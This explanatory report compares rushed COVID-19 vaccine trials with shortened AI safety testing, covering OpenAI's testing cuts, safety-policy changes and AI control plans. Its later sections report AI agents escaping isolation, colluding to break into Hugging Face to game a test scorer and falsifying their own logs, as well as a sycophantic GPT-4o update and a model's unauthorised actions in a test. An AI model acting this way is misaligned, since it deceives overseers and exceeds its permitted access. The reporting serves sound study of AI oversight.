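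The trial produced weaker evidence about the people in most danger. Only five of the cases were in people aged 75 or over. All five had received the placebo, but the interval for the vaccine's efficacy in that age group ran from below zero to 100%. Among everyone over 55, there were 48 cases in the placebo group and 3 in the vaccine group, which made protection in the oldest people likely but did not prove it. Severe COVID-19 was also rare, with nine cases in the placebo group and one in the vaccine group after the first dose.

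Vaccination often caused a day or two of fatigue, headache or fever, and about 4% of recipients had severe fatigue after the second dose. Serious medical events were about equally common among vaccine recipients (0.6%) and placebo recipients (0.5%). Two vaccine recipients and four placebo recipients died, and the investigators attributed none of the deaths to the injections.

The timing of the analyses in Pfizer's trial depended on how many participants caught COVID-19, so rising infection rates shortened the trial. Pfizer had planned a first analysis at 32 cases but dropped it after discussions with the FDA. By the time the company ran its first analysis, there were 94 cases. It announced that result on 9 November and the final result, based on 170 cases, nine days later.

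### Why the FDA asked for two months

In October 2020 the FDA asked vaccine makers to follow at least half of their trial participants for at least two months after the last dose. It generally expects at least six months of follow-up for a licence. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (Krause and Gruber, 2020), two senior FDA vaccine officials explained that harms plausibly linked to vaccination generally start within six weeks, so two months would leave time to notice and assess them. The officials also wanted to know whether protection faded almost at once. The first antibodies peak within about four weeks, so a steep decline might begin to show in the second month.

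Peter Marks, who oversaw vaccines at the FDA, named Guillain-Barré syndrome among the harms he had in mind. He said the rule was "not perfect" (Mezher, 2020, *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*). He was also willing to accept seven weeks (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*).

The six-week figure came from experience with older vaccines, and Krause and Gruber conceded that new technologies were a reason to wait longer. A World Health Organization draft had proposed three months. Two months of follow-up would have missed the harm from the dengue vaccine, which emerged in the third year, and probably many of the narcolepsy cases after Pandemrix.

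The political objection was that two months was too long. President Donald Trump had repeatedly said that a vaccine would be ready before the election on 3 November, which the rule made very unlikely, and he called the guidance "a political move". White House concerns delayed its publication by more than three weeks, according to a congressional report covered by Local 10 (2022). Two administration officials disputed this at the time, telling reporters that the guidance had simply gone through review (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2020). Marks complained in an email that the ambiguity was causing more problems than a decision either way (Stars and Stripes, 2022). On 6 October the FDA published the two-month condition in briefing papers for its outside advisers, and the White House approved the full guidance later that day.

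The rule caused little delay. Pfizer announced its first efficacy result on 9 November and applied for authorisation on 20 November, after reaching the safety milestone. Without the rule, it might have applied about eleven days earlier. Because of the rule, the FDA had data covering the period in which most known vaccine injuries begin.

### What nobody knew in December 2020

FDA reviewers listed the gaps in the evidence when they authorised the vaccine. They could not say how long protection would last beyond two months, whether vaccinated people would still pass on the virus, or how safe the vaccine was for pregnant women and children under 16. They also warned that wider use might reveal harms that the trial was too small or too short to detect.

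One such harm appeared within days. The trial had excluded people with a history of serious allergic reactions to vaccines. When Britain began vaccinating on 8 December, two people with a history of anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, had it again. American surveillance soon recorded about 11 cases per million doses of the Pfizer vaccine, according to GAO. Most began within 15 minutes, so clinics could watch people briefly after the injection and treat them.

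Researchers needed to keep a placebo group to learn how long protection lasted. Krause and Gruber had argued that authorisation should not by itself lead companies to vaccinate that group. But participants, especially those at high risk, had a strong claim to a vaccine that worked. From 14 December, as participants became eligible for vaccination, Pfizer told them which injection they had received and offered the vaccine to those who had received the placebo, according to an FDA statistical review released by the House Oversight Committee (2024).

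The trial still produced useful later evidence. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) reported that protection declined gradually, from about 96% in the first two months to about 84% after four months. Once the placebo comparison ended, researchers had to rely mostly on comparing people who had chosen vaccination with people who had not, and those comparisons are easier to misread.

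The vaccine's effect on transmission was uncertain because the trial mainly counted people with symptoms, but some officials spoke as though it were settled. In March 2021, CDC director Rochelle Walensky said that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus", a claim the agency soon qualified. Later studies found that vaccination partly reduced transmission and that this effect weakened with time and with new variants.

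### Blood clots and heart inflammation

AstraZeneca's and Johnson & Johnson's vaccines use a harmless adenovirus, a relative of some common cold viruses, to carry the instructions for the spike protein. In March 2021 European doctors began reporting an unusual illness in people who had recently received AstraZeneca's vaccine. The patients had blood clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, and too few platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. On 15 March the German regulator reported seven cases of the brain clots among 1.6 million recipients, when it would have expected about one. German and Norwegian researchers soon found antibodies in patients' blood that activated platelets, which made a causal link much more convincing.

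The British rate of about 1 case per 63,000 first doses was low, but nearly one in five of the patients died. Whether the risk was worth taking depended on age and on how much virus was circulating. In April 2021 the Winton Centre at Cambridge University estimated that, when infection was uncommon, vaccinating 100,000 people in their twenties would prevent 0.8 intensive care admissions over 16 weeks and cause 1.1 serious clotting cases. Vaccinating the same number of people in their sixties would prevent 14.1 admissions and cause 0.2 clotting cases.

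Regulators responded differently because their countries had different alternatives to the AstraZeneca vaccine. Many European governments suspended it in mid-March, and most resumed using it within weeks, with age limits. Britain offered other vaccines to people under 30 and then to those under 40. Denmark, which had few infections and enough of the mRNA vaccines, stopped using AstraZeneca's altogether.

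The United States paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 13 April 2021 after six cases of a rare clotting disorder among 6.8 million recipients. It resumed use ten days later with a warning. By March 2022 officials had confirmed 60 cases, about 3 per million doses, of which nine were fatal. The FDA restricted the vaccine that May, mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different COVID-19 vaccine.

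Some people developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after receiving an mRNA vaccine. Israel, which had vaccinated its population early, noticed cases among young men in the spring of 2021. American surveillance later found about 106 cases per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine in boys aged 16 and 17. The rate was far lower in women and older men. Most patients were hospitalized, but most recovered quickly.

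The FDA added a warning about myocarditis in June 2021. The CDC's advisers estimated that a million second doses in males aged 12 to 29 would cause 39 to 47 cases of myocarditis and prevent about 560 hospital admissions for COVID-19. Several Nordic countries later stopped giving Moderna's vaccine to young men because their data showed a higher rate of myocarditis after it than after Pfizer's. Moderna's dose contained 100 micrograms of mRNA, compared with Pfizer's 30. A lower dose might have caused fewer cases, but nobody has established that the dose explains the difference.

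The trials were too small to expose either harm, and following the same volunteers for longer would not have helped. The clots usually appeared within a month of vaccination and the myocarditis within a week, so the two-month rule covered both. When Pfizer tested its vaccine in children aged 12 to 15, about 570 boys received it. Surveillance later found about 71 cases of myocarditis per million second doses among boys of that age. At that rate, the trial had roughly a 4% chance of including even one case.

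While FDA staff were still assessing the myocarditis reports, their superiors hurried the review of Pfizer's vaccine for a full licence. According to Krause, the vaccine office thought it could finish by 15 September 2021. Even that date left no time for the FDA's own laboratory to test the vaccine. The law does not require this testing, but the agency often does it before licensing a new type of vaccine. In July the acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, put Marks in charge of the review. Woodcock and Marks cited rising infections and said that states could not require vaccination until the vaccine was licensed. The FDA licensed it on 23 August.

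Krause lost responsibility for the review and resigned soon afterwards, so he is not a neutral witness. But people could already get the vaccine under the emergency authorisation, so the urgent reason to license it was to persuade or compel more people to take it.

### Vaccines approved before large trials

Russia approved a vaccine before starting its phase 3 trial. On 11 August 2020 the country's health ministry registered Sputnik V, an adenovirus vaccine from Moscow's Gamaleya institute. Researchers had given it to 76 volunteers, with no placebo group. The phase 3 trial began the following month.

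The vaccine appeared to work. In February 2021 Gamaleya's researchers reported 16 cases among 14,964 people who received it and 62 among 4,902 who received a placebo, an efficacy of 91.6%. Outside scientists pointed out inconsistencies in the published numbers and asked for the underlying data, which the institute did not release. The World Health Organization and the European Medicines Agency began reviews but never approved the vaccine.

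Early registration gained Russia very little time, since it began mass vaccination in December 2020, the same month as Britain and the United States. In a Levada Center poll in early 2021, 62% of Russians said they did not want Sputnik V. Distrust of the government and of medicine in general probably explains part of that figure, so it can't be attributed entirely to the early approval.

China began giving vaccines from Sinopharm and Sinovac to selected workers in July 2020, before phase 3 results, so the first recipients could not know how much protection they had, if any. A Brazilian trial later found that Sinovac's vaccine prevented only about half of symptomatic cases, though it protected better against severe illness.

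### Was the testing still too slow?

By December 2020, COVID-19 was killing more than 10,000 people a day worldwide, and some critics thought researchers could have found out months earlier whether the vaccines worked. In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed replacing the usual phase 3 trial with a challenge trial, which would deliberately infect young, healthy volunteers after giving them a vaccine or a placebo.

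Supporters of deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines argued that society already lets people take comparable risks for others. Early estimates put the risk of death from infection at about 3 in 10,000 for people in their twenties, similar to the risk of donating a kidney. More than 30,000 people registered interest in volunteering through the campaign group 1Day Sooner.

Opponents replied that doctors did not know the long-term effects of infection and had no reliable cure for a volunteer who became severely ill. A vaccine that protected people in their twenties might not protect people in their eighties. And a trial of 100 people was too small to detect uncommon harms, so developers would still need to give the vaccine to thousands of others and follow them. Eyal and colleagues accepted the last point and proposed running a larger safety study, which would also have taken time,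 alongside the challenge trial.

Britain eventually ran the first such study, though it did not test a vaccine. Beginning in March 2021, researchers led by Imperial College London put a tiny dose of virus into the noses of 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29. Of the 34 they analysed, 18 became infected, and none became seriously ill. The virus became detectable about two days after exposure and peaked at about five days. Rapid home tests were good at showing when people were likely to be infectious. Ordinary trials could not easily provide such precise information about the course of infection.

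By then Pfizer's result was four months old. A challenge trial could have produced a result sooner only if researchers had prepared a suitable strain and established a safe dose by about September 2020. Supporters of challenge trials can fairly blame some of the delay on hesitant governments. The trials would also have been more valuable if infections had stayed low. In later challenge trials, researchers at Oxford struggled to infect people who had already had COVID-19, even with 10,000 times the starting dose.

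Some critics object that the FDA took three weeks to act on Pfizer's application and authorised the vaccine nine days after Britain did. The delay mattered, but supply limited what an earlier decision could have achieved. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses in the United States, about a third of what they were due to deliver by the end of March, according to GAO. Governments have since backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat.

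### How many lives the vaccines saved

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in 185 countries and territories between December 2020 and December 2021. They fitted a model of the epidemic to officially reported deaths, then ran it again without vaccines. Fitting the model to excess deaths, which include COVID-19 deaths missing from official counts, raised the estimate to 19.8 million.

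John Ioannidis and colleagues published a much lower estimate in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025: 2.5 million lives saved by October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. They multiplied the likely number of infections by the risk of death at each age and by the vaccines' effectiveness, which they assumed was 75% before the Omicron variant and 50% afterwards. Their main estimate left out people whom vaccination protected indirectly by slowing the spread of the virus. Watson and colleagues included that benefit, but their model may have overstated how many people would have died without vaccines, since frightened people would probably have reduced their contacts.

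A World Health Organization study estimated that the vaccines had saved 1.6 million lives in 34 European countries and territories by March 2023. That is almost two thirds of Ioannidis's central estimate for the whole world, so his estimate may be too low. Even his estimate amounts to one death prevented for every 5,400 doses. In Britain, AstraZeneca's vaccine caused roughly one death from clotting for every 350,000 first doses.

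These averages combine age groups that benefited very differently. Ioannidis estimates that 90% of the lives saved were among people aged 60 or over, and about 0.01% among people under 20. Myocarditis mostly affected teenage boys and young men, who had much less to gain from a quick authorisation.

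## How has the testing of AI models been shortened, and what followed?

The developers of COVID-19 vaccines saved time mainly by cutting the waits between tests. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has shortened the tests themselves.

### From six months to a few days

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after about six months of testing. One tester later told the Financial Times that it took two months to find some of the model's dangerous abilities.

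GPT-4o had a more hurried launch in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a date OpenAI's leaders had already chosen. According to one employee, the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its research on keeping advanced AI under control, resigned the week of the launch and complained that safety had come second to "shiny products".

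In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. The tests that staff reportedly hurried concerned catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so a longer round of the same tests would probably not have examined how the model behaved over months of conversation with a distressed teenager.

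The Financial Times reported a further cut in testing time in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had only days to evaluate o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and people involved called the work less thorough and under-resourced. The newspaper had eight sources, including OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Windows Central treated the report as support for Leike's complaint.

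METR, an outside nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, said something similar on the record. It wrote that it had evaluated o3 in "a relatively short time" and with only simple tools. It expected that the model would have performed better if testers had put in more effort, so its results may have understated what o3 could do.

The Financial Times's sources also complained that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. The company replied that the versions were "basically identical". OpenAI had also promised to give models extra training in dangerous subjects, to see how much they could help someone determined to misuse them. According to the newspaper, it had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. Both practices substitute one model for another, which would weaken the evidence however long the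 tests lasted.

OpenAI did not dispute that testing took less time. It attributed the change to greater efficiency, including automated tests, and said it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It is unclear how much the shorter tests miss. GPT-4's testers took two months to discover some of its abilities, and would have missed them if they had stopped after a week. But testers in 2025 had a better idea of where to look, and a computer can repeat in hours a set of questions that once took people weeks. Automation is less able to replace an expert who spends weeks adapting an attack to the model's answers.

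Developers rarely publish how long outside testers had with a model, so it is hard to tell whether testers of 2026 models had more time or less than o3's testers.

### Rivals as a reason

According to the Financial Times's sources, OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, and *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) also gives competition as the reason. This reason differs from the argument from urgency because the deadline is a rival's launch, and missing it mostly hurts the company. To make it an argument about safety, the company has to add that the public would be worse off if the rival got ahead.

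American developers often say this about China. In March 2025, OpenAI told the US government that America's lead in AI was narrow and shrinking. But it was arguing for relief from state AI laws and did not ask for shorter safety tests.

Several companies have written their rivals into their safety policies. In the 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its testing for severe risks, has contained a more detailed clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on these conditions:

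- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done so.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

The last condition is meant to stop two companies from lowering their safeguards in turn. To meet it, OpenAI would have to know how good its rival's safeguards are, and developers keep much of that information secret. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the condition. The same revision removed mass manipulation and disinformation from the framework's list of dangers. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the company no longer treats them as a critical risk.

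Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company withdrew its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. In the new policy, Anthropic reasoned that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them. It added that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and that more responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

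Anthropic still expects to hold back a dangerous model in some circumstances, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. A promise to delay would therefore apply only while Anthropic believed it was well ahead of its rivals, when delay would hurt it least.

Anthropic's reasoning depends on how close its rivals are to releasing an equally dangerous model. It also assumes that one more company releasing such a model would not add much danger, which is doubtful for some risks. If five companies each run poorly controlled AI agents, there are five possible sources of an accident, and a pause by one company removes one of them. But someone who wants help making a weapon needs only one unsafe model, so one company's restraint does less good while others offer the same ability.

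### The defence of releasing in stages

OpenAI also has an argument for early release that does not depend on rivals. In what it calls "iterative deployment", it releases a series of gradually more capable models, watches how people use them and improves the safeguards before the next release. The company once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single sudden event, and thought the only way to prepare was to treat much weaker systems as though they were already dangerous. In 2019 it initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, which largely failed to appear. It now expects a continuous series of systems, and believes developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

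The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* and predicts that developers who wait for problems to appear will respond too late. He thinks people can learn little from the mistake over GPT-2 unless they understand exactly why the decision was wrong.

Releasing a model in stages defers some of its testing until after release. Medicine does this too, because some harms are too rare for any trial to find. Staged release works best if the first release is small, people notice harm quickly and the developer can undo the release. If a model runs on the company's own computers, the company can withdraw it within a day or so, much faster than doctors could recall a vaccine, and doctors can't reverse an injection they have already given. But a developer that lets the public download a model cannot take it back. Even a day is long enough for harm to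 spread far if the model is an agent that acts on its own.

David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, criticized the company's trial-and-error approach when he resigned in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued in an essay for The Atlantic that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing with the systems' abilities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him describing his colleagues as smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He complained, however, that the company "sprints from one launch to the next".

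OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," a spokesperson said, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

The first half of Robinson's argument is hard to dispute. If a company finds some problems by releasing its models, some users will meet those problems before the company fixes them. OpenAI accepts this in its defence and assumes that each failure will be small enough to learn from. The disagreement is over whether failures will stay that small.

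Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations and airports, where several independent protections keep one person's error from causing a disaster. Those industries learned much from accidents, but their engineers also understand in detail how a reactor or an aircraft fails. Robinson conceded that AI lacks an equivalent science. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he called for researchers to develop one and thought new laws would not be enough.

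### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, but it also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The following account comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is unusually frank about the company's mistakes.

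OpenAI improves its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's responses and training makes highly rated ones more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

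The update then went through the company's usual tests:

| Test | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of questions | Skills such as mathematics and coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly whether a malicious user could get harmful help, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not block the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |
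| Hands-on use by expert testers | Whether the model's behaviour seemed right | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

The expert testers did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI's managers had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good numbers, and they relied on the numbers, which the company later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI mentions no deadline and does not say that it shortened any of these tests. But its launch process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were working on related problems. A dedicated test would probably have caught the fault, since experts sensed it before the launch and OpenAI could see it within two days of the full release.

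A longer trial with users might not have helped. The trial partly measured whether people approved of the model's answers, and OpenAI had just trained the model to win that approval. Approval was a surrogate endpoint for whether the model was good for people, and the training had improved the surrogate while making the real outcome worse, much as the heart drugs had in the CAST trial. A trial with more users and more weeks would have measured approval more precisely, but it still would not have measured the harm.

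By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has not said how many people the update harmed, or how badly. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a rare harm could have affected many people.

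The episode offers some support for releasing updates in stages. Real use exposed a fault that the tests had missed, and OpenAI could undo the update in days. But after the small trial, OpenAI extended the update to everyone within two days, which left little time to notice problems at an intermediate stage.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. It would release some updates first to volunteers who agreed to give feedback. It also said it would announce small updates and explain their known limitations, because it had concluded that no launch is really small.

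### The attack on Hugging Face

The failure of July 2026 was far more serious and happened before any release. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Some of them found one another and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had mistakenly given impossible tasks to most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat. These agents hoped to find out at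 Hugging Face how the program that scored the test worked, so that they could fool it. The investigators found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

Some agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The investigators found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. As far as their written reasoning showed, the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program, not people. But people use the same records to judge whether a model is safe, so test results are less reliable when those records are poorly protected.

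#### The warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, list them:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw | Time before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet | About six weeks |
| 27 June | After an automated security alert, another team found evidence of related activity | Two weeks |
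| 5 July | An outage on the message board led staff to open a security incident | Six days |

The attack took place on 11 July, and OpenAI needed about another week to work out what was happening. The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they would have to a team that saw only one. But somebody had noticed part of the problem in each case, so somebody also had to connect the reports and stop the tests, and better detection alone would not have been enough.

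The late-May warning resembles one that Cutter Laboratories had in 1955, when it found contaminated lots of polio vaccine and threw them away without telling the government. A fault in one batch, or one agent, can be evidence of a problem in the whole process, but the people in charge can act on it only if they hear about it.

#### Did a shortened test cause it?

No one has shown that a lack of time caused the attack. OpenAI has not blamed a deadline. Wijk and colleagues could not have settled the matter, because they studied mainly what the agents did and why, and did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident or plans to prevent another. Robinson cited the incident as an example of what trial and error leads to, and haste may well have played a part, but a general complaint about the pace of work does not show that anyone cut a particular test short.

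There is better evidence that OpenAI had left a safeguard incomplete. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every test and training run in which models could use tools. OpenAI has since strengthened the barriers that isolate agents from the internet and from one another, and begun testing those barriers continuously with simulated attacks. If it had done this before July, it would probably have prevented the attack or ended it sooner. More than two days passed between the first message on the board and the break-in. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another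 30 minutes.

Testing single agents for longer, or testing more of them one at a time, might have missed the danger. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group achieved goals that its members probably could not have achieved alone, partly because some agents ruined their own chances of success to gather information for the others. Such behaviour appears only when many agents can communicate with one another.

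OpenAI estimates that better monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company that wants to move fast therefore has a reason to do less of it, even if nobody sets a deadline.

#### A short investigation

The investigation itself was a shortened test. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI to examine more than a thousand long transcripts. They relied on one of OpenAI's models to do much of the reading, and a version of that model had taken part in the attack. They could not run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. They could examine only activity from 26 June to 13 July, although it had begun weeks earlier and continued afterwards.

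Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, said that their understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" during their final visit, when they received much more complete data. If they had stopped one visit earlier, they would have published a different account. They took no payment from OpenAI and reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important from their findings without their disclosing it.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. METR also suggests narrower initial inquiries that would overlap with the full investigation. These could quickly establish the basic facts and inform the public while the search for the cause continues.

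Within days of disclosing the incident, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed the risks of its models, according to a Financial Times report cited by Calcalist. The work may continue elsewhere, but closing the team makes it harder for outsiders to know who is responsible for the tests.

### When companies stopped or waited

If competition made delay impossible, companies would never pause. In the second half of 2026 the two best-known developers did so several times.

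| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | The release of its new model, Astra | No fixed length |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until it has more evidence that the model behaves as intended |
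| Around 1 September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Training of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI delayed Astra because early tests suggested that the model might have reached "critical" ability in cyberattacks, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios reported that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI used its two-week pause in August to strengthen its test environments and have red teams attack them. It also planned to check its safeguards in smaller training runs before attempting the largest one, an order similar to that of clinical trials.

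The News International also reports, without naming a source, that OpenAI cancelled its latest model after tests revealed safety problems. If true, this is a stronger example than any of the pauses, because the company gave up a product over test results.

Anthropic's first pause followed two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cyber test run by AISI. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. Both had endorsed an open letter in which more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to help build a way to slow development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could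 verify instead of "ad hoc decisions". He said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

The delay in November is harder to explain as a reaction, since Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. He said Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows people's intentions and values. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It also postponed some product launches, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026). In the same announcement, Amodei called for a legal waiting period before a much stronger model helps build its successor.

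*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. This is weak evidence against the claim that a developer must lose heavily by waiting, because the rise covers only one morning's trading and may have had other causes, including rumours of a breakthrough at the company.

Anthropic announced this delay nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, so a company may still choose to wait without a binding commitment. The pauses of known length lasted weeks, while GPT-4's testers had six months. Most of these pauses followed an incident or an alarming test result.

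Anthropic has said it may extend the latest delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January 2027. That condition will mean more if the company decides beforehand what evidence would satisfy it, which President Ford's advisers never did for swine flu in 1976.

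## Which AI safety plans rely on measures not yet validated?

Anthropic wants to use part of its latest delay to improve its next model's alignment. How much it can achieve in six weeks, or in three years, depends on whether its safety methods work. Several published plans rely on methods that nobody has yet shown to work on models as powerful as the ones the plans' writers expect. The writers mostly admit this, and argue that better methods may not be ready in time.

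### How short timelines change researchers' priorities

Some safety researchers hope to understand AI models so thoroughly that a developer could be confident a model was safe before using it. This could take decades, if it is possible at all. Others improve existing tools, such as filters and monitoring systems, which developers can use immediately but which come without guarantees. A researcher who expects dangerous AI in 20 years can reasonably spend ten of them on theory, while one who expects it in three years needs something that works sooner.

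In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that methods with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time. They said that more ad hoc methods, based on experiment, would be ready sooner but have "rough edges".

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, has moved in the same direction. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on safety problems it could help solve directly. Anthropic's team once aimed mainly to understand fully how models work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately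 or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include recent misbehaviour by AI systems, so forecasts of more powerful AI do not fully explain the change.

### Hobbhahn's plan

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research tried to say what an AI company should do if it fully expected to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most mental work, by 2027. He assumed the company would follow his safety plan but would not accept a delay of more than three months.

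His own median forecast was that AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027. He thought that by then the company had, at a minimum, to stop anyone from stealing the model and to make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research was not scheming successfully. He assumed there would be no major research breakthroughs or major new laws before then, and only somewhat better versions of the tools developers already had.

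He put the most urgent measures in a first layer. Each depends on an assumption, given in the right-hand column.

| Measure | How it would help | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Keep models' written reasoning readable | People can see what a model is planning | The text reflects the model's real reasons, and companies accept the extra cost |
| Monitor reasoning and actions | Other AI systems flag dangerous behaviour as it happens | The monitors catch serious cases without too many false alarms |
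| Control | Restrictions limit the damage even if the model is scheming | The red team that tests the restrictions attacks them about as well as the model could |
| Study scheming | Researchers learn when it arises and how to detect it | Models that researchers train to scheme resemble models that scheme without such training |
| Evaluations | Developers learn whether the other measures work | Models behave in tests as they do in use |
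| Security | Nobody can steal the model, and it cannot copy itself elsewhere | Companies begin the work years ahead |

Hobbhahn put fundamental research in a second layer of his plan. He wanted it to continue, but thought that working out the fundamentals first was too risky if only two or three years remained.

The plan therefore needed a lot of validation that did not yet exist. Hobbhahn guessed that building tests for monitoring and control would take at least as much work as inventing the methods. He thought nobody had tried very hard to make simple monitors work in practice, although some would cost almost nothing to run. He also thought it was probably impossible to meet the strictest published security recommendations within two or three years.

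He acknowledged other weaknesses. He wanted companies to accept up to twice the cost in normal use, and five times the cost in high-stakes use, to keep models' reasoning readable. But a company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay that. He compared the plan to giving a car brakes without considering seat belts or airbags, and asked others to propose something better.

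### DeepMind's "anytime" measures

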